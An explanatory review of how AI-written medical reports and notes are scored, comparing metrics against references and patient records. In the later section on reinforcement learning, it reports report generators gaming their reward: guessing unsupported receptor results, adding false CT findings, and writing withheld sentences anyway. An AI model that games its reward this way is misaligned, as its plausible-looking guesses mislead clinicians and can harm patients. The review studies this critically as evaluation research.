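*Holtercare-Bench* (Xie, Cui and colleagues, 2026) contains 788 recordings of 13 to 24 hours, each with annotated beats and rhythm events and a report. The benchmark has two report-writing tasks, both graded by GPT-5-mini. The first asks for a statistical overview, and its rubric gives 85 of 100 points for numbers, such as the average heart rate and the percentage of time above 100 beats per minute. A program could check each of these numbers directly against the annotated signal. But the rubric gives more points for stating the length of the recording (15) than for stating the maximum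 heart rate (10).

A report could omit a three-second run of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart that can be life-threatening, and still have the right average heart rate and percentages after rounding, because the run takes up only 0.0035% of a day (calculated).

The second task, a general summary, does cover such events. Its rubric gives 10 points for including all severe events, the same as for sorting extra beats into single beats, pairs and longer runs. A summary that omitted the ventricular tachycardia but had no other fault could therefore score 90.

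Some of the benchmark's question-answering tasks ask for a count instead of a report. Their score is

score = 100 / (1 + e^((MAE − μ)/σ))

where MAE is the model's average counting error, and μ and σ are the median and standard deviation that place the baseline models near 50. The score depends on how badly those models count. If μ and σ were both 1,000 beats, a model that was wrong by 1,000 beats on average would score 50, and one that counted perfectly would score only 73 (calculated).

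GPT-5-mini also wrote the benchmark's questions from the annotations and is one of the models tested, so it may have an advantage. Xie and colleagues state that cardiologists verified the rubric and the consistency of the automatic scoring. In the multiple-choice tasks, which need no judge, locating an event was much harder than noticing it. GPT-5-mini was right 76% of the time about whether an abnormality occurred, but chose the correct times in only 34% of cases. Since the annotations give the time of each event, a program could check every severe event separately, so that a three-second run would count as much as an hour-long one.

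## Discharge summaries and visit notes checked against the patient record

A checker can compare a discharge summary with the hospital notes, or a visit note with the transcript. Most studies still score the generated text against the clinician's document. That document is a poor reference because clinicians include facts that the AI system never received, such as a plan agreed at the bedside, and leave out useful facts that the system did receive.

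### Sorting facts by where they come from

Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how often this happens, using a method they call FairSumEval. They took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and the medically trained Med42-v2-70B, each wrote a discharge summary from the notes of the stay. A third model, GPT-OSS 120B, then did the sorting:

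1. It split the physician's summary and the generated summary into single facts.
2. It looked for each fact in the notes that the two models had received. Every meaningful detail had to be there, so a plausible inference didn't count as support.
3. It checked whether the other summary also contained the fact.

The answers put each fact into one of six groups.

| The fact appears in | The notes support it | No support found in the notes |
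|---|---|---|
| Both summaries | Match | Match that the notes can't explain |
| Physician's summary only | Omission of available information | Information the model may never have had |
| Generated summary only | Supported addition | Possible hallucination |

In an invented example, a patient goes home after pneumonia. The physician's summary includes "repeat chest X-ray in six weeks", and the generated summary doesn't. A score that uses the physician's summary as the reference counts this as an omission. But the physician decided on the X-ray while writing the summary, and no earlier note mentions it, so the plan wasn't in the model's input.

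The generated summary also mentions an 8 mm lung nodule, which is missing from the physician's summary. The mention looks like a hallucination when the draft is scored against the physician's summary. But the CT report in the patient's notes describes the nodule, so the addition is supported and may be the most useful sentence in the draft.

Such changes of class are very common. The totals and percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

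| | Llama-3.3-70B | Med42-v2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent omissions (only in the physician's summary) | 30,915 | 30,172 |
| Of these, no support found in the notes | 26,705 (86%) | 26,571 (88%) |
| Of these, supported by the notes | 4,210 | 3,601 |
| Apparent hallucinations (only in the generated summary) | 6,231 | 8,534 |
| Of these, supported by the notes | 3,574 (57%) | 4,829 (57%) |
| Of these, no support found in the notes | 2,657 | 3,705 |
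| Generated facts that match the reference without support | 946 | 635 |

The real failures include 4,210 facts that Llama left out even though the physician had included them and its source notes contained them, about 21 per summary. Llama recovered 33% of such facts, and Med42 recovered 43% (calculated). The last row shows a failure that reference scoring rewards. Some of those 946 facts may be sound inferences, but others are probably lucky guesses, like the receptor results in generated pathology reports.

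Checking against the reference also makes Med42 appear to invent much more than Llama, although the notes support almost the same share of each model's facts (64% for Med42 and 65% for Llama). The reference contains only 28% of the facts that Med42 wrote, compared with 40% of Llama's.

### Why so little of the reference has support

Of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries, only 18.8% had support in the notes. A system that wrote down all the supported facts and no others would therefore have a fact recall of 0.19. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, found another sign of the mismatch in the same collection. In their test set, the average discharge summary was about as long as the notes behind it (2,081 words versus 2,078). They had excluded admissions with very long notes, which lowers the average for the notes and makes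 the comparison somewhat extreme.

The 18.8% would probably rise if the models received more of the record. Dua and colleagues supplied only written notes, without the laboratory results and drug orders that hospitals store as structured data. For 86 admissions, they also dropped the later notes to fit the models' input limit. The share was even lower (14.3%) in the 114 admissions where all the notes fitted, so dropping notes isn't the main cause.

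The sorting contains errors. Five clinicians agreed with 19 of the 20 support decisions they checked, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 88% of the 797 it checked. Claude found support for 14% of the facts that GPT-OSS had marked as unsupported. If Claude's decisions were right and the same error rates applied to the physicians' facts, about 28% of those facts would have support (calculated), so most of the reference would still lack it. Two other models, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, gave similar results.

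### Text overlap and unsupported facts

FairSumEval also produces two overlap scores, one for supported facts and one for the rest:

overlap = M / (R + G − M)

R is the number of facts in the physician's summary, and G is the number in the generated summary. M is the average of the number of physician's facts that the generated summary covers and the number of generated facts that the physician's summary covers. For Llama's supported facts, M is (2,091 + 3,240)/2 = 2,665.5, and the overlap is 2,665.5/(6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5), or 0.255. The average for unsupported facts is only 0.030. Part of that gap is due to length, because physicians wrote 27,221 unsupported facts and Llama wrote 3,603. Even if each of Llama's unsupported facts had matched a different one from the physicians, the overlap would have been only 0.13 (calculated).

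Text-overlap metrics correlate more strongly with the overlap of unsupported facts than with the overlap of supported ones. For Llama, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with unsupported-fact overlap and 0.10 with supported-fact overlap. For BLEU-4, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.04, and Med42 showed the same pattern. This is probably because unsupported facts make up most of the reference. A developer who selects systems by ROUGE-L could end up with drafts that contain more plausible plans and instructions but cover the patient's record no better.

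Separating the two kinds of missing fact is a fair way to score the model, but the patient with pneumonia still needs the repeat X-ray. A hospital that wants to know how much a physician must add to each draft should count both kinds.

### Errors in the reference notes

Visit notes have a more complete source, since the transcript contains everything anyone said. Two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, pair simulated consultations with reference notes, and many studies score AI notes against these references. Fox and colleagues checked the reference notes against the transcripts before building their omission benchmark. All 53 usable PriMock57 notes and all 45 usable ACI-Bench notes had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note, respectively.

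Language models did this auditing, so the counts could include harmless differences or false alarms, although the models had instructions not to penalize valid paraphrases. They found 1,030 discrepancies in PriMock57 and graded 345 of them as critical. Of the 1,030, 56% were missing facts, which a concise note may leave out on purpose. Other discrepancies are plainly errors, such as a note that recorded a definite diagnosis when the doctor had told the patient, "i think you've got a little contusion".

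Clinicians have confirmed the problem in ACI-Bench. For *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians checked 40 ACI-Bench reference notes sentence by sentence, along with the facts a model had extracted from each transcript. One note, for a patient who came in with right arm pain, describes an examination of the left wrist.

| | First reading by clinicians | After review of disagreements with LLM judges |
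|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences (of 1,878) | 44 | 102 (5.4%) |
| Facts wrongly left out (of 2,062) | 334 | 368 (17.8%) |

After the review, all 40 notes had an omission and 32 had a hallucination. The reviewer could see the judges' verdicts, which may have inflated the second column, but the first reading was done without them and already found more than eight missing facts per note. When another clinician reread ten notes, agreement on individual items was moderate for hallucinations (kappa 0.41) and better for omissions (0.61). Gupta and colleagues work for Suki, which sells an AI scribe, so they have a commercial interest in showing that human notes are imperfect.

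An AI note that correctly describes the right arm would lose points against this reference, and one that repeated the mistake would gain them.

In some specialties, the transcript is also an incomplete source. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, studied 45 rehabilitation sessions in which therapists wrote down how patients walked and how much help they needed. Nobody says most of this aloud. Five language models labeled each of the therapists' 862 claims as supported or unsupported by the transcript, and by majority vote 475 (55%) were unsupported. One AI system, Qwen3-235B, recovered 64% of the supported claims and 17% of the others. A single recall score would penalize it for omitting information that was not in the transcript. The labels are uncertain, though, since all five models agreed on fewer than half of the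 claims.

### How often AI scribes make mistakes

Published error rates for AI scribes and similar systems vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because the systems differ and partly because studies count different things.

The best-known sentence-level figures come from a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues. Clinicians in that study reviewed nearly 13,000 generated sentences, according to Hossain and colleagues. Fox and colleagues cite three other human audits that report omissions as a share of all errors. One of them, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), tested a general chatbot instead of a commercial scribe.

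Fox and colleagues' companion study, *One note in three* (2026), counts whole notes, covering 565 that three commercial scribes wrote for the same 142 consultations. A panel verified each suspected failure, and clinicians checked samples without knowing the earlier verdicts. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* counts individual data points in simulated medication histories, where the scribe also received video. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* records only whether each of six products made a given kind of error at least once.

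| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | 1.47% hallucinations, 3.45% omissions |
| Three audits cited by Fox and colleagues | Errors | 54% to 86.3% are omissions |
| *One note in three* | Notes | 31.3% have at least one verified failure |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | Data points | 2% wrong (36 wrong entries, 10 omissions) |
| *Evaluating the Usability* | Products | All six left something out |

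An error rate that looks small per sentence can look large per note. The ACI-Bench notes that Gupta and colleagues checked averaged 47 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences in notes of that length are hallucinations, and the errors are spread at random, about half of the notes contain at least one (calculated). Errors tend to cluster, however, which lowers the share of notes affected. In ACI-Bench, 5.4% of sentences were hallucinated. A random spread would put an error in 93% of notes, but 80% had one.

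Omission rates may also have a different denominator from other error rates, because a missing fact isn't one of the generated sentences. If Asgari and colleagues used the same denominator for both of their percentages, omissions made up 70% of the errors. If they measured omissions per transcript sentence, and the transcripts had four times as many sentences as the notes, the share would be 90% (calculated). Both values are near the range from the other audits, but we can't tell from the percentages alone which is right.

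The share of errors that are omissions also depends on how much a note is expected to contain. A medication history has fixed entries, such as the drug's name, strength and dose. The scribe in that study filled in nearly all of them, and most of its mistakes were wrong entries. For a free-text note, an auditor first has to decide which of the facts mentioned belong in it, and a stricter auditor will find more omissions in the same note.

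Such decisions change the census's rate, which falls from 31.3% to 24.8% when invented identity details and dates are excluded. A scribe connected to the patient's record would have filled in those fields automatically. The 618 findings in the census aren't all separate mistakes, because one product wrote two notes per consultation and a single misunderstanding could count twice. The largest group of findings was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. For telephone consultations, two of the three products described a physical examination, which can't have taken place.

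### What MedCon and entailment scores capture

ACI-Bench introduced MedCon, a metric for clinical content. A program finds medical concepts in the generated and reference notes by matching them to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large medical vocabulary, so synonyms can match. MedCon is the F1 between the two sets of concepts, which don't record what each note states about them. In an invented example, the reference reads "pain in the knee, no fever" and the generated note reads "fever, no pain in the knee". If the program finds knee, pain and fever in both, MedCon is 1.

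Gupta and colleagues tested a simplified version of MedCon that uses a fixed word list by introducing one error at a time into ACI-Bench notes. Inventing a normal examination finding did not change the score to three decimal places, and neither did giving the wrong sex for the patient. The score fell most, by 0.037, when they deleted a descriptive detail. The original MedCon has a larger vocabulary, so its score might change if an invented finding introduces a new concept.

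Hossain and colleagues point out that MedCon also excludes procedures and activities, which make up most of a therapy note, although it includes anatomy, devices and disorders. A generated note could describe the wrong exercises without lowering its MedCon score.

Entailment scores compare complete statements. Hossain and colleagues used a version called FactEHR, in which a language model splits both notes into short claims and discards any claim that isn't supported by the note it came from. Recall is the share of the clinician's claims that follow from the generated note. In the knee example, "no fever" doesn't follow from "fever", so a competent judge would mark both claims as missing.

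The same change can affect the two metrics quite differently. Hossain and colleagues generated ACI-Bench notes with two prompts, their own and one borrowed from another system. The borrowed prompt contained two complete ACI-Bench consultations with their notes and an instruction to include citations.

| System | Prompt | MedCon recall (%) | Entailment recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Own prompt | 58.4 | 76.8 |
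| Qwen2.5-72B | With ACI-Bench examples | 66.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Own prompt | 60.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | With ACI-Bench examples | 68.1 | 83.5 |

The second prompt raised MedCon recall by almost 8 points and entailment recall by less than 2. The prompts differ in other ways too, but the examples probably taught the models to use the benchmark's terms and headings. If so, MedCon partly measures how closely a note matches the benchmark's style, as BLEU does for pathology reports.

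Any fault in the reference still carries over to entailment recall. Hossain and colleagues developed a revision step that finds concepts missing from a draft and adds them. The transcript supported 75% of the 4,703 claims it added to rehabilitation notes, but average precision measured against the therapists' short notes fell from 26.3% to 22.0%. The other quarter of the added claims may be invented, or the judge may have missed support for them in a long transcript.

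Other entailment scores, such as SummaC, check the generated text against the source instead of a reference. Like the LLM judges that checked only whether visit notes were supported by the source, they can't penalize a poor choice of facts. In Dua and colleagues' tests, SummaC correlated only weakly with both overlap scores.

### Comparisons with physicians' ratings

Rodrigues and Lopes scored nine versions of five language models on 982 MIMIC-III admissions, and a clinician rated the models' summaries for three of those admissions. The table shows five of the nine versions. The rating is the average of scores for completeness, correctness and conciseness, each on a scale of one to five.

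| System | ROUGE-L (%) | BLEU (%) | SummaC (%) | Clinician's rating (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, not fine-tuned | 8.2 | 1.30 | 53.1 | 1.0 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 10.2 | 0.19 | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 12.8 | 0.32 | 64.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 15.4 | 3.07 | 57.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4, one example | 11.4 | 0.33 | 53.0 | 3.0 |

Llama-2 received the lowest possible rating on every criterion, yet its BLEU score was four times that of GPT-4 with one example, the system the clinician rated highest. The two systems' SummaC scores were almost equal. Across all nine systems, Spearman's correlation with the clinician's rating is −0.08 for BLEU, −0.04 for SummaC, 0.75 for BERTScore and 0.77 for ROUGE-L (calculated). ROUGE-L and BERTScore could therefore separate very poor systems from better ones, but both ranked Gemini with one example above GPT-4.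 These correlations depend on one clinician's review of three admissions, and Rodrigues and Lopes call the review preliminary.

*LCDS* (Yuan, Rui and colleagues, 2025) compared three systems on 150 records from 15 hospital departments, and the metrics matched the experts' judgments completely.

| System | ROUGE-L | LLM judge (of 100) | Medical experts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 24.7 | 31.4 |
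| GPT-4o with LCDS | 40.2 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned model with LCDS | 77.6 | 75.3 | 79.5 |

LCDS selects the relevant parts of the record and applies rules for each section of the summary. The three systems differ so much that almost any metric would rank them correctly, and two rankings of three systems would match by chance one time in six. The experts also scored standardization, so a system trained to follow the usual format could score higher on both their ratings and ROUGE-L. These results don't show whether ROUGE-L can be used to choose between two good systems or to find a single dangerous summary among 150.

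Physicians don't rate their colleagues' documents as fully complete either. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physician-written notes received higher average ratings than generated ones on all six criteria. The physician-written notes scored lowest on completeness, at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for the generated notes.

In a much larger comparison, Gupta and colleagues ran LLM judges on 1,446 visit notes from a commercial scribe, each rated from one to five by the clinician in daily use. The judges checked for problems such as omissions and unsupported sentences, without access to the ratings. Notes in which the judges found more problems got lower ratings on average, but the correlation was only −0.15. When a clinician's comment named a particular defect, the error rate from the judge for that defect had almost no correlation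 with the rating (0.01).

Weak judges may explain some of this. The ratings may also contribute, since they were optional and could reflect many things besides accuracy. A clinician who rates a note soon after the visit may also overlook what is missing. By the judges' count, even top-rated notes omitted about 21% of the facts from the consultation, and about 6% of the sentences in those notes had no support.

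## What happens when systems are trained on these scores

Developers also use automatic scores to train report generators. A score's errors matter more in training than in ranking, because training changes the generator to produce reports that score higher, whether or not they are more accurate.

### How a score becomes a training target

A report generator first learns to predict each next word in clinicians' reports. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, which works on whole reports:

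1. The model writes several reports for the same scan. They differ because it picks each word at random from the likely candidates.
2. A program scores each report, usually against the reference. This score is the reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the others for that scan.
4. It adjusts the model so that the word choices in the better reports become more likely and those in the worse reports less likely.
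5. It repeats this for the whole training set, often several times.

A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the comparison in step 3 with

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r is a report's reward and A sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. Suppose four reports score 0.400, 0.400, 0.400 and 0.404. The last one gets an A of about 1.7, exactly what it would get if the scores were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 (calculated). If the four reports are equally correct, an error of 0.004 in the score decides which one the model learns from. Random errors largely cancel out over many scans, but a systematic preference pushes the model the same way each time.

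Text-overlap metrics have this kind of bias. In an invented example, a 20-word pathology report ends with "estrogen receptor positive", and the generated report matches the other 17 words exactly. The table uses the formulas from the first section.

| Generated report ends with (calculated) | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "estrogen receptor positive" (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
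| "estrogen receptor negative" (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| No receptor result | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 2.62 |

When the reference gives a receptor result, a wrong result scores higher than no result on all three metrics, because two of its three words match. When the reference gives none, adding one lowers the sum of the three scores from 3.00 to 2.74. Guessing therefore raises the average score if enough references contain a result. If 80% of the results are positive and the model always writes "positive", more than about 43% of references must contain one (calculated).

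### Rewarding overlap in pathology reports

Khan and colleagues used the sum of these three metrics as the reward in the last training stage of CLASP, their breast cancer report generator. For each slide, the model wrote five reports, and the program compared each report's reward with the average reward of the other four. Khan and colleagues then checked the finished reports against the patients' clinical records, which were not used in training.

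| | Before the reward | After the reward | After, with receptor results withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.127 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.289 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Macro-F1 against the records | 0.313 | 0.328 | 0.222 |
| Contradiction rate | 0.185 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Reports that state progesterone receptor status | 50% | 67% | 5% |

The reward raised ROUGE-L slightly, and the gain in BLEU-4 could be due to chance. The contradiction rate rose by 0.047 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.072). The interval accounts for variation in which patients were tested, but not for differences between training runs. The size of the increase is uncertain because those differences were large, with a standard deviation of 0.059 across the three runs after training with the reward.

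The model had learned to state what reports usually contain. It gave estrogen and progesterone receptor results in about two thirds of its reports, up from about half before training with the reward; pathologists gave them in 35% to 39% of theirs. It stated lymph-node status in 95% of reports, up from 88%. These three variables account for about four fifths of the increase in contradictions (calculated). Roughly half of the estrogen and progesterone receptor results contradicted the record both before and after training with the reward (calculated), so the model was guessing more often, with about the same accuracy.

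More guesses also produce more lucky guesses, which is why macro-F1 rose as well. Comparing the AI-written reports with the pathologists' wouldn't have revealed the problem either. After training with the reward, two CRQS error rates measured against the pathologist's report fell slightly, hallucinations from 0.443 to 0.439 and conflicting values from 0.284 to 0.272, though both changes could be due to chance.

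CLASP's tendency to name both breasts may have the same cause. The final system named both in 67 of 92 reports, compared with 11 for a version without the reward or the planning steps. Because the planning steps also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Khan and colleagues also tried other rewards and compared results on their validation set. In one run, rewarding only BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L raised BLEU-4 from 0.143 to 0.148 but lowered METEOR from 0.173 to 0.167 and the F1 for findings from 0.438 to 0.409. They then added METEOR to the reward. In an earlier trial, which rewarded BLEU-4 without giving the model a planned length, the sampled reports grew to more than 180 words and validation BLEU-4 fell from 0.109 to 0.054 within two passes through the data. The cause was probably unstable training rather than exploitation of the score, since BLEU-4 itself got worse.

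Rewarding findings directly didn't help either. Khan and colleagues added a score that compares the findings in the generated report with those in the reference and gives precision more weight than recall. The F1 for findings fell in every run. This may be because a reward weighted towards precision favours stating fewer findings. The 792 training reports may also be too few to learn from such a reward.

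### Withholding the receptor results

Khan and colleagues then stopped the trained model from reporting receptor status, which the routine stain can't show. CLASP plans each report as a sequence of sentence types before writing it, so they removed the receptor sentences from the plan and the receptor finding from the list of findings to state. A program deleted any receptor sentence the model still wrote.

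The last step was essential because the model still wrote roughly one receptor sentence per report, even when its plan included none. Telling a reward-trained model to leave something out may therefore not be enough, and it is safer to check its output separately.

Withholding lowered the contradiction rate from 0.232 to 0.130. Part of this drop is automatic, because a report with fewer statements has fewer chances to contain a contradiction. But the reports were no worse on tumour type, which the slide does show (F1 of 0.53, against 0.52 before). The reports also lost their correct receptor statements, and macro-F1 fell from 0.328 to 0.222. It's debatable how much this loss matters, since no laboratory test supported those statements. The oncologist still needs the receptor results, so a pathologist would have to add them.

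BLEU-4 fell to 0.127, the same as MI-Gen's score on this benchmark. A developer who used BLEU-4 to choose between the two versions of CLASP would pick the one that contradicts patients' records nearly twice as often.

The method worked less well for lymph nodes. Pathologists also mention them in sentences about the operation or other tissue, so after the program deleted the lymph-node sentences, 69% of reports still stated whether the cancer had spread to the nodes. The contradiction rate for this variable fell only from 0.46 to 0.39.

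### Five rewards for the same CT model

The most direct comparison of rewards for CT is in *Astra* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model for chest and abdominal CT. Before training, Wang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the radiologists' reports in a fixed order by body region and remove the normal findings. They then used GRPO to train copies of the same starting model, each with a different reward.

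One of the rewards was FORTE, which looks for four kinds of keywords: degree (such as size), location, features and diagnosis. The original version first pairs sentences from the two reports, so it can end up comparing a liver cyst in one with a kidney cyst in the other. Wang and colleagues instead compared the reports region by region, and two clinicians helped them build a larger list of keywords and synonyms.

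The table shows results for 1,564 chest CT cases from CT-RATE. Label F1 is pooled over the 18 findings. The columns for correct and false findings give the number per 100 findings in the radiologists' reports, calculated from precision and recall.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Label F1 | Correct | False | RaTEScore | FORTE (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.216 | 0.510 | 46 | 36 | 0.389 | 0.402 |
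| BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.531 | 51 | 42 | 0.407 | 0.449 |
| 18 labels | 0.392 | 0.220 | 0.547 | 54 | 43 | 0.387 | 0.402 |
| RaTEScore | 0.355 | 0.237 | 0.538 | 55 | 48 | 0.433 | 0.443 |
| FORTE, original | 0.421 | 0.219 | 0.499 | 43 | 30 | 0.405 | 0.433 |
| FORTE, revised | 0.417 | 0.237 | 0.548 | 54 | 43 | 0.412 | 0.468 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model exploited the RaTEScore reward, because its text-overlap scores fell sharply. This is weak evidence, since the label reward also lowered ROUGE-L, and a report can lose overlap by using different words for the same facts. Label F1 and FORTE rose with the RaTEScore reward, although neither was part of it.

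The false findings are a better reason for concern. The RaTEScore reward added about eight correct findings per 100 but also 13 false ones, while the revised FORTE reward added about seven or eight of each. BLEU-4 fell from 0.203 to 0.154 while METEOR, which favours recall, rose, which is consistent with longer reports. The model may have learned to mention more findings whether or not the scan showed them. RaTEScore would only partly penalise this, because a wrong entity still earns some credit for its similarity to the closest entity in the reference. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and reading the reports would be a better test.

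The overlap reward used the same three metrics as in pathology but had a different effect on the CT reports, where label F1 rose from 0.510 to 0.531. Removing the normal findings may explain this, because most of the remaining text describes abnormalities, and matching more of it usually means getting more of them right. Wang and colleagues could also have missed a similar problem, because they compared the CT reports only with the radiologists' reports, and the harm in pathology appeared in a comparison with the patients' records.

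Training on the 18 labels improved label F1, but RaTEScore and FORTE hardly changed, and the part of FORTE that covers size and severity fell from 0.390 to 0.367. This reward gives credit for naming a listed finding but not for describing it correctly. CRG uses the same labels, so it would have the same problem if developers used it as a reward.

The two versions of FORTE show how much a flaw in the score can matter. After extra training with the original version, the model reported fewer correct findings than before. When trained with the revised version instead, it matched the model trained on the labels themselves on label F1 and scored higher on FORTE and RaTEScore.

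Even the revised version checks only for keywords, so a bare list of the right words under each region would score as high as a proper description. Two safeguards limit this kind of exploitation. GRPO penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, and Wang and colleagues, whose language model tended to repeat itself, set the reward to zero for any report that did so.

### Results at other hospitals

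The best evidence that a clinical reward can help comes from three hospitals whose reports weren't used in training. The table compares the model before and after training with the revised FORTE reward. Precision and recall come from a classifier that wasn't part of the reward and that covers 18 chest findings and 30 abdominal findings.

| Test set (400 scans each) | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
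|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.516 | 0.568 | 0.341 | 0.436 |
| Abdomen 1 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 0.383 | 0.524 |
| Abdomen 2 | 0.282 | 0.366 | 0.527 | 0.760 |
| Abdomen 3 | 0.305 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.605 |

Recall and precision both rose in all four sets, so the reports became more accurate on these findings. If the model had only learned to list more findings, recall would have risen but precision would have fallen. Precision is still low for the abdomen, where more than 60% of the findings on the list that the model reports don't appear in the radiologist's report.

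Some of the improvement may be specific to the score used as the reward. On these and two other external collections, FORTE, the rewarded score, rose by an average of 45%, compared with 32% for label F1 and 13% for RaTEScore, though percentages on different scales aren't strictly comparable.

Some patients' reports can get worse even when the average improves. On CT-RATE, accuracy on the listed findings rose for 39.6% of cases and fell for 21.9%.

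Wang and colleagues also had six radiologists write reports with and without drafts from the finished model. The drafts shortened the work on chest scans by 29.6%. Two senior radiologists, who didn't know which reports had used drafts, rated the abdominal reports written with drafts 11.3% more complete. These results support the finished system, but the study didn't include drafts from the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the reward contributed.

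### Paying for the process as well as the report

*RadAgent* starts from a draft by CT-CHAT and checks it with ten tools, such as a disease classifier and programs that outline organs. Reinforcement learning trains the language model that decides which tool to use next. The reward is mainly the sum of two F1 scores, one for the 18 CT-RATE labels and one for all abnormal findings that a language model extracts from the generated and reference reports. A finding in the wrong location gets half credit.

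The second score covers findings outside the list and gives no credit for normal statements. In an example from the paper, the reference describes a large pleural effusion and kidney stones, along with many normal findings. One generated report copies the normal findings, denies the effusion and omits the stones. Another correctly reports the effusion but has only one sentence about normal findings. GREEN is 0.88 for the first report and 0.22 for the second, so using it as a reward would teach the model to prefer the report that misses both abnormalities. The F1 for abnormal findings is 0 for the first and 0.67 for the second (calculated).

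That calculation divides the matches by the number of findings in the generated report to get precision. The paper's text instead defines the divisor as the number in the reference report, which would not penalize invented findings. This is probably a slip in the text, but anyone who reuses the reward should check the code.

The rest of the reward is for using the tools well. When the researchers left out the part for following a checklist and using tools in a sensible order, the trained model stopped following the checklist, even though its instructions still included it. The checklist covers the liver, spine, ribs and breasts, which the 18 labels barely cover. When the researchers included this part of the reward from the start, the model explored fewer ways of using the tools and report quality suffered, so they introduced it after 90 of the 150 training steps.

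The trained system scored higher than CT-CHAT by 5.8 points in F1 averaged over the 18 findings and by 5.1 points in pooled F1. The same classifier supplied the labels for both the reward and this test, so part of the gain could come from wording that the classifier recognizes more easily. The published percentages imply a pooled F1 of about 0.32 (calculated), roughly what a program would get by reporting all 18 findings in every patient.

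The reward isn't responsible for the whole improvement over CT-CHAT either, because the system already had a higher average F1 with the same tools and no reinforcement learning. Training seems to have helped most on RadChestCT, a collection from another hospital, where the system's pooled F1 was lower than CT-CHAT's before training and higher afterward. The classifier was the same there too, so a check by radiologists would be more convincing.

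### Clinical notes, ECG and MRI

Comparable experiments on visit notes, discharge summaries, ECG reports and MRI reports seem rare, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how the scores work. A model rewarded by an LLM judge that checks only whether the transcript supports a visit note could raise its score by leaving out any fact it might get wrong. The rubric from the ECG-R1 study would instead favour longer reports.

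These effects should be easier to measure for notes and ECGs than for CT. Researchers could train the same model with and without the reward, then count how many facts from the transcript each note contains, or check each interval stated in an ECG report against the recorded signal.
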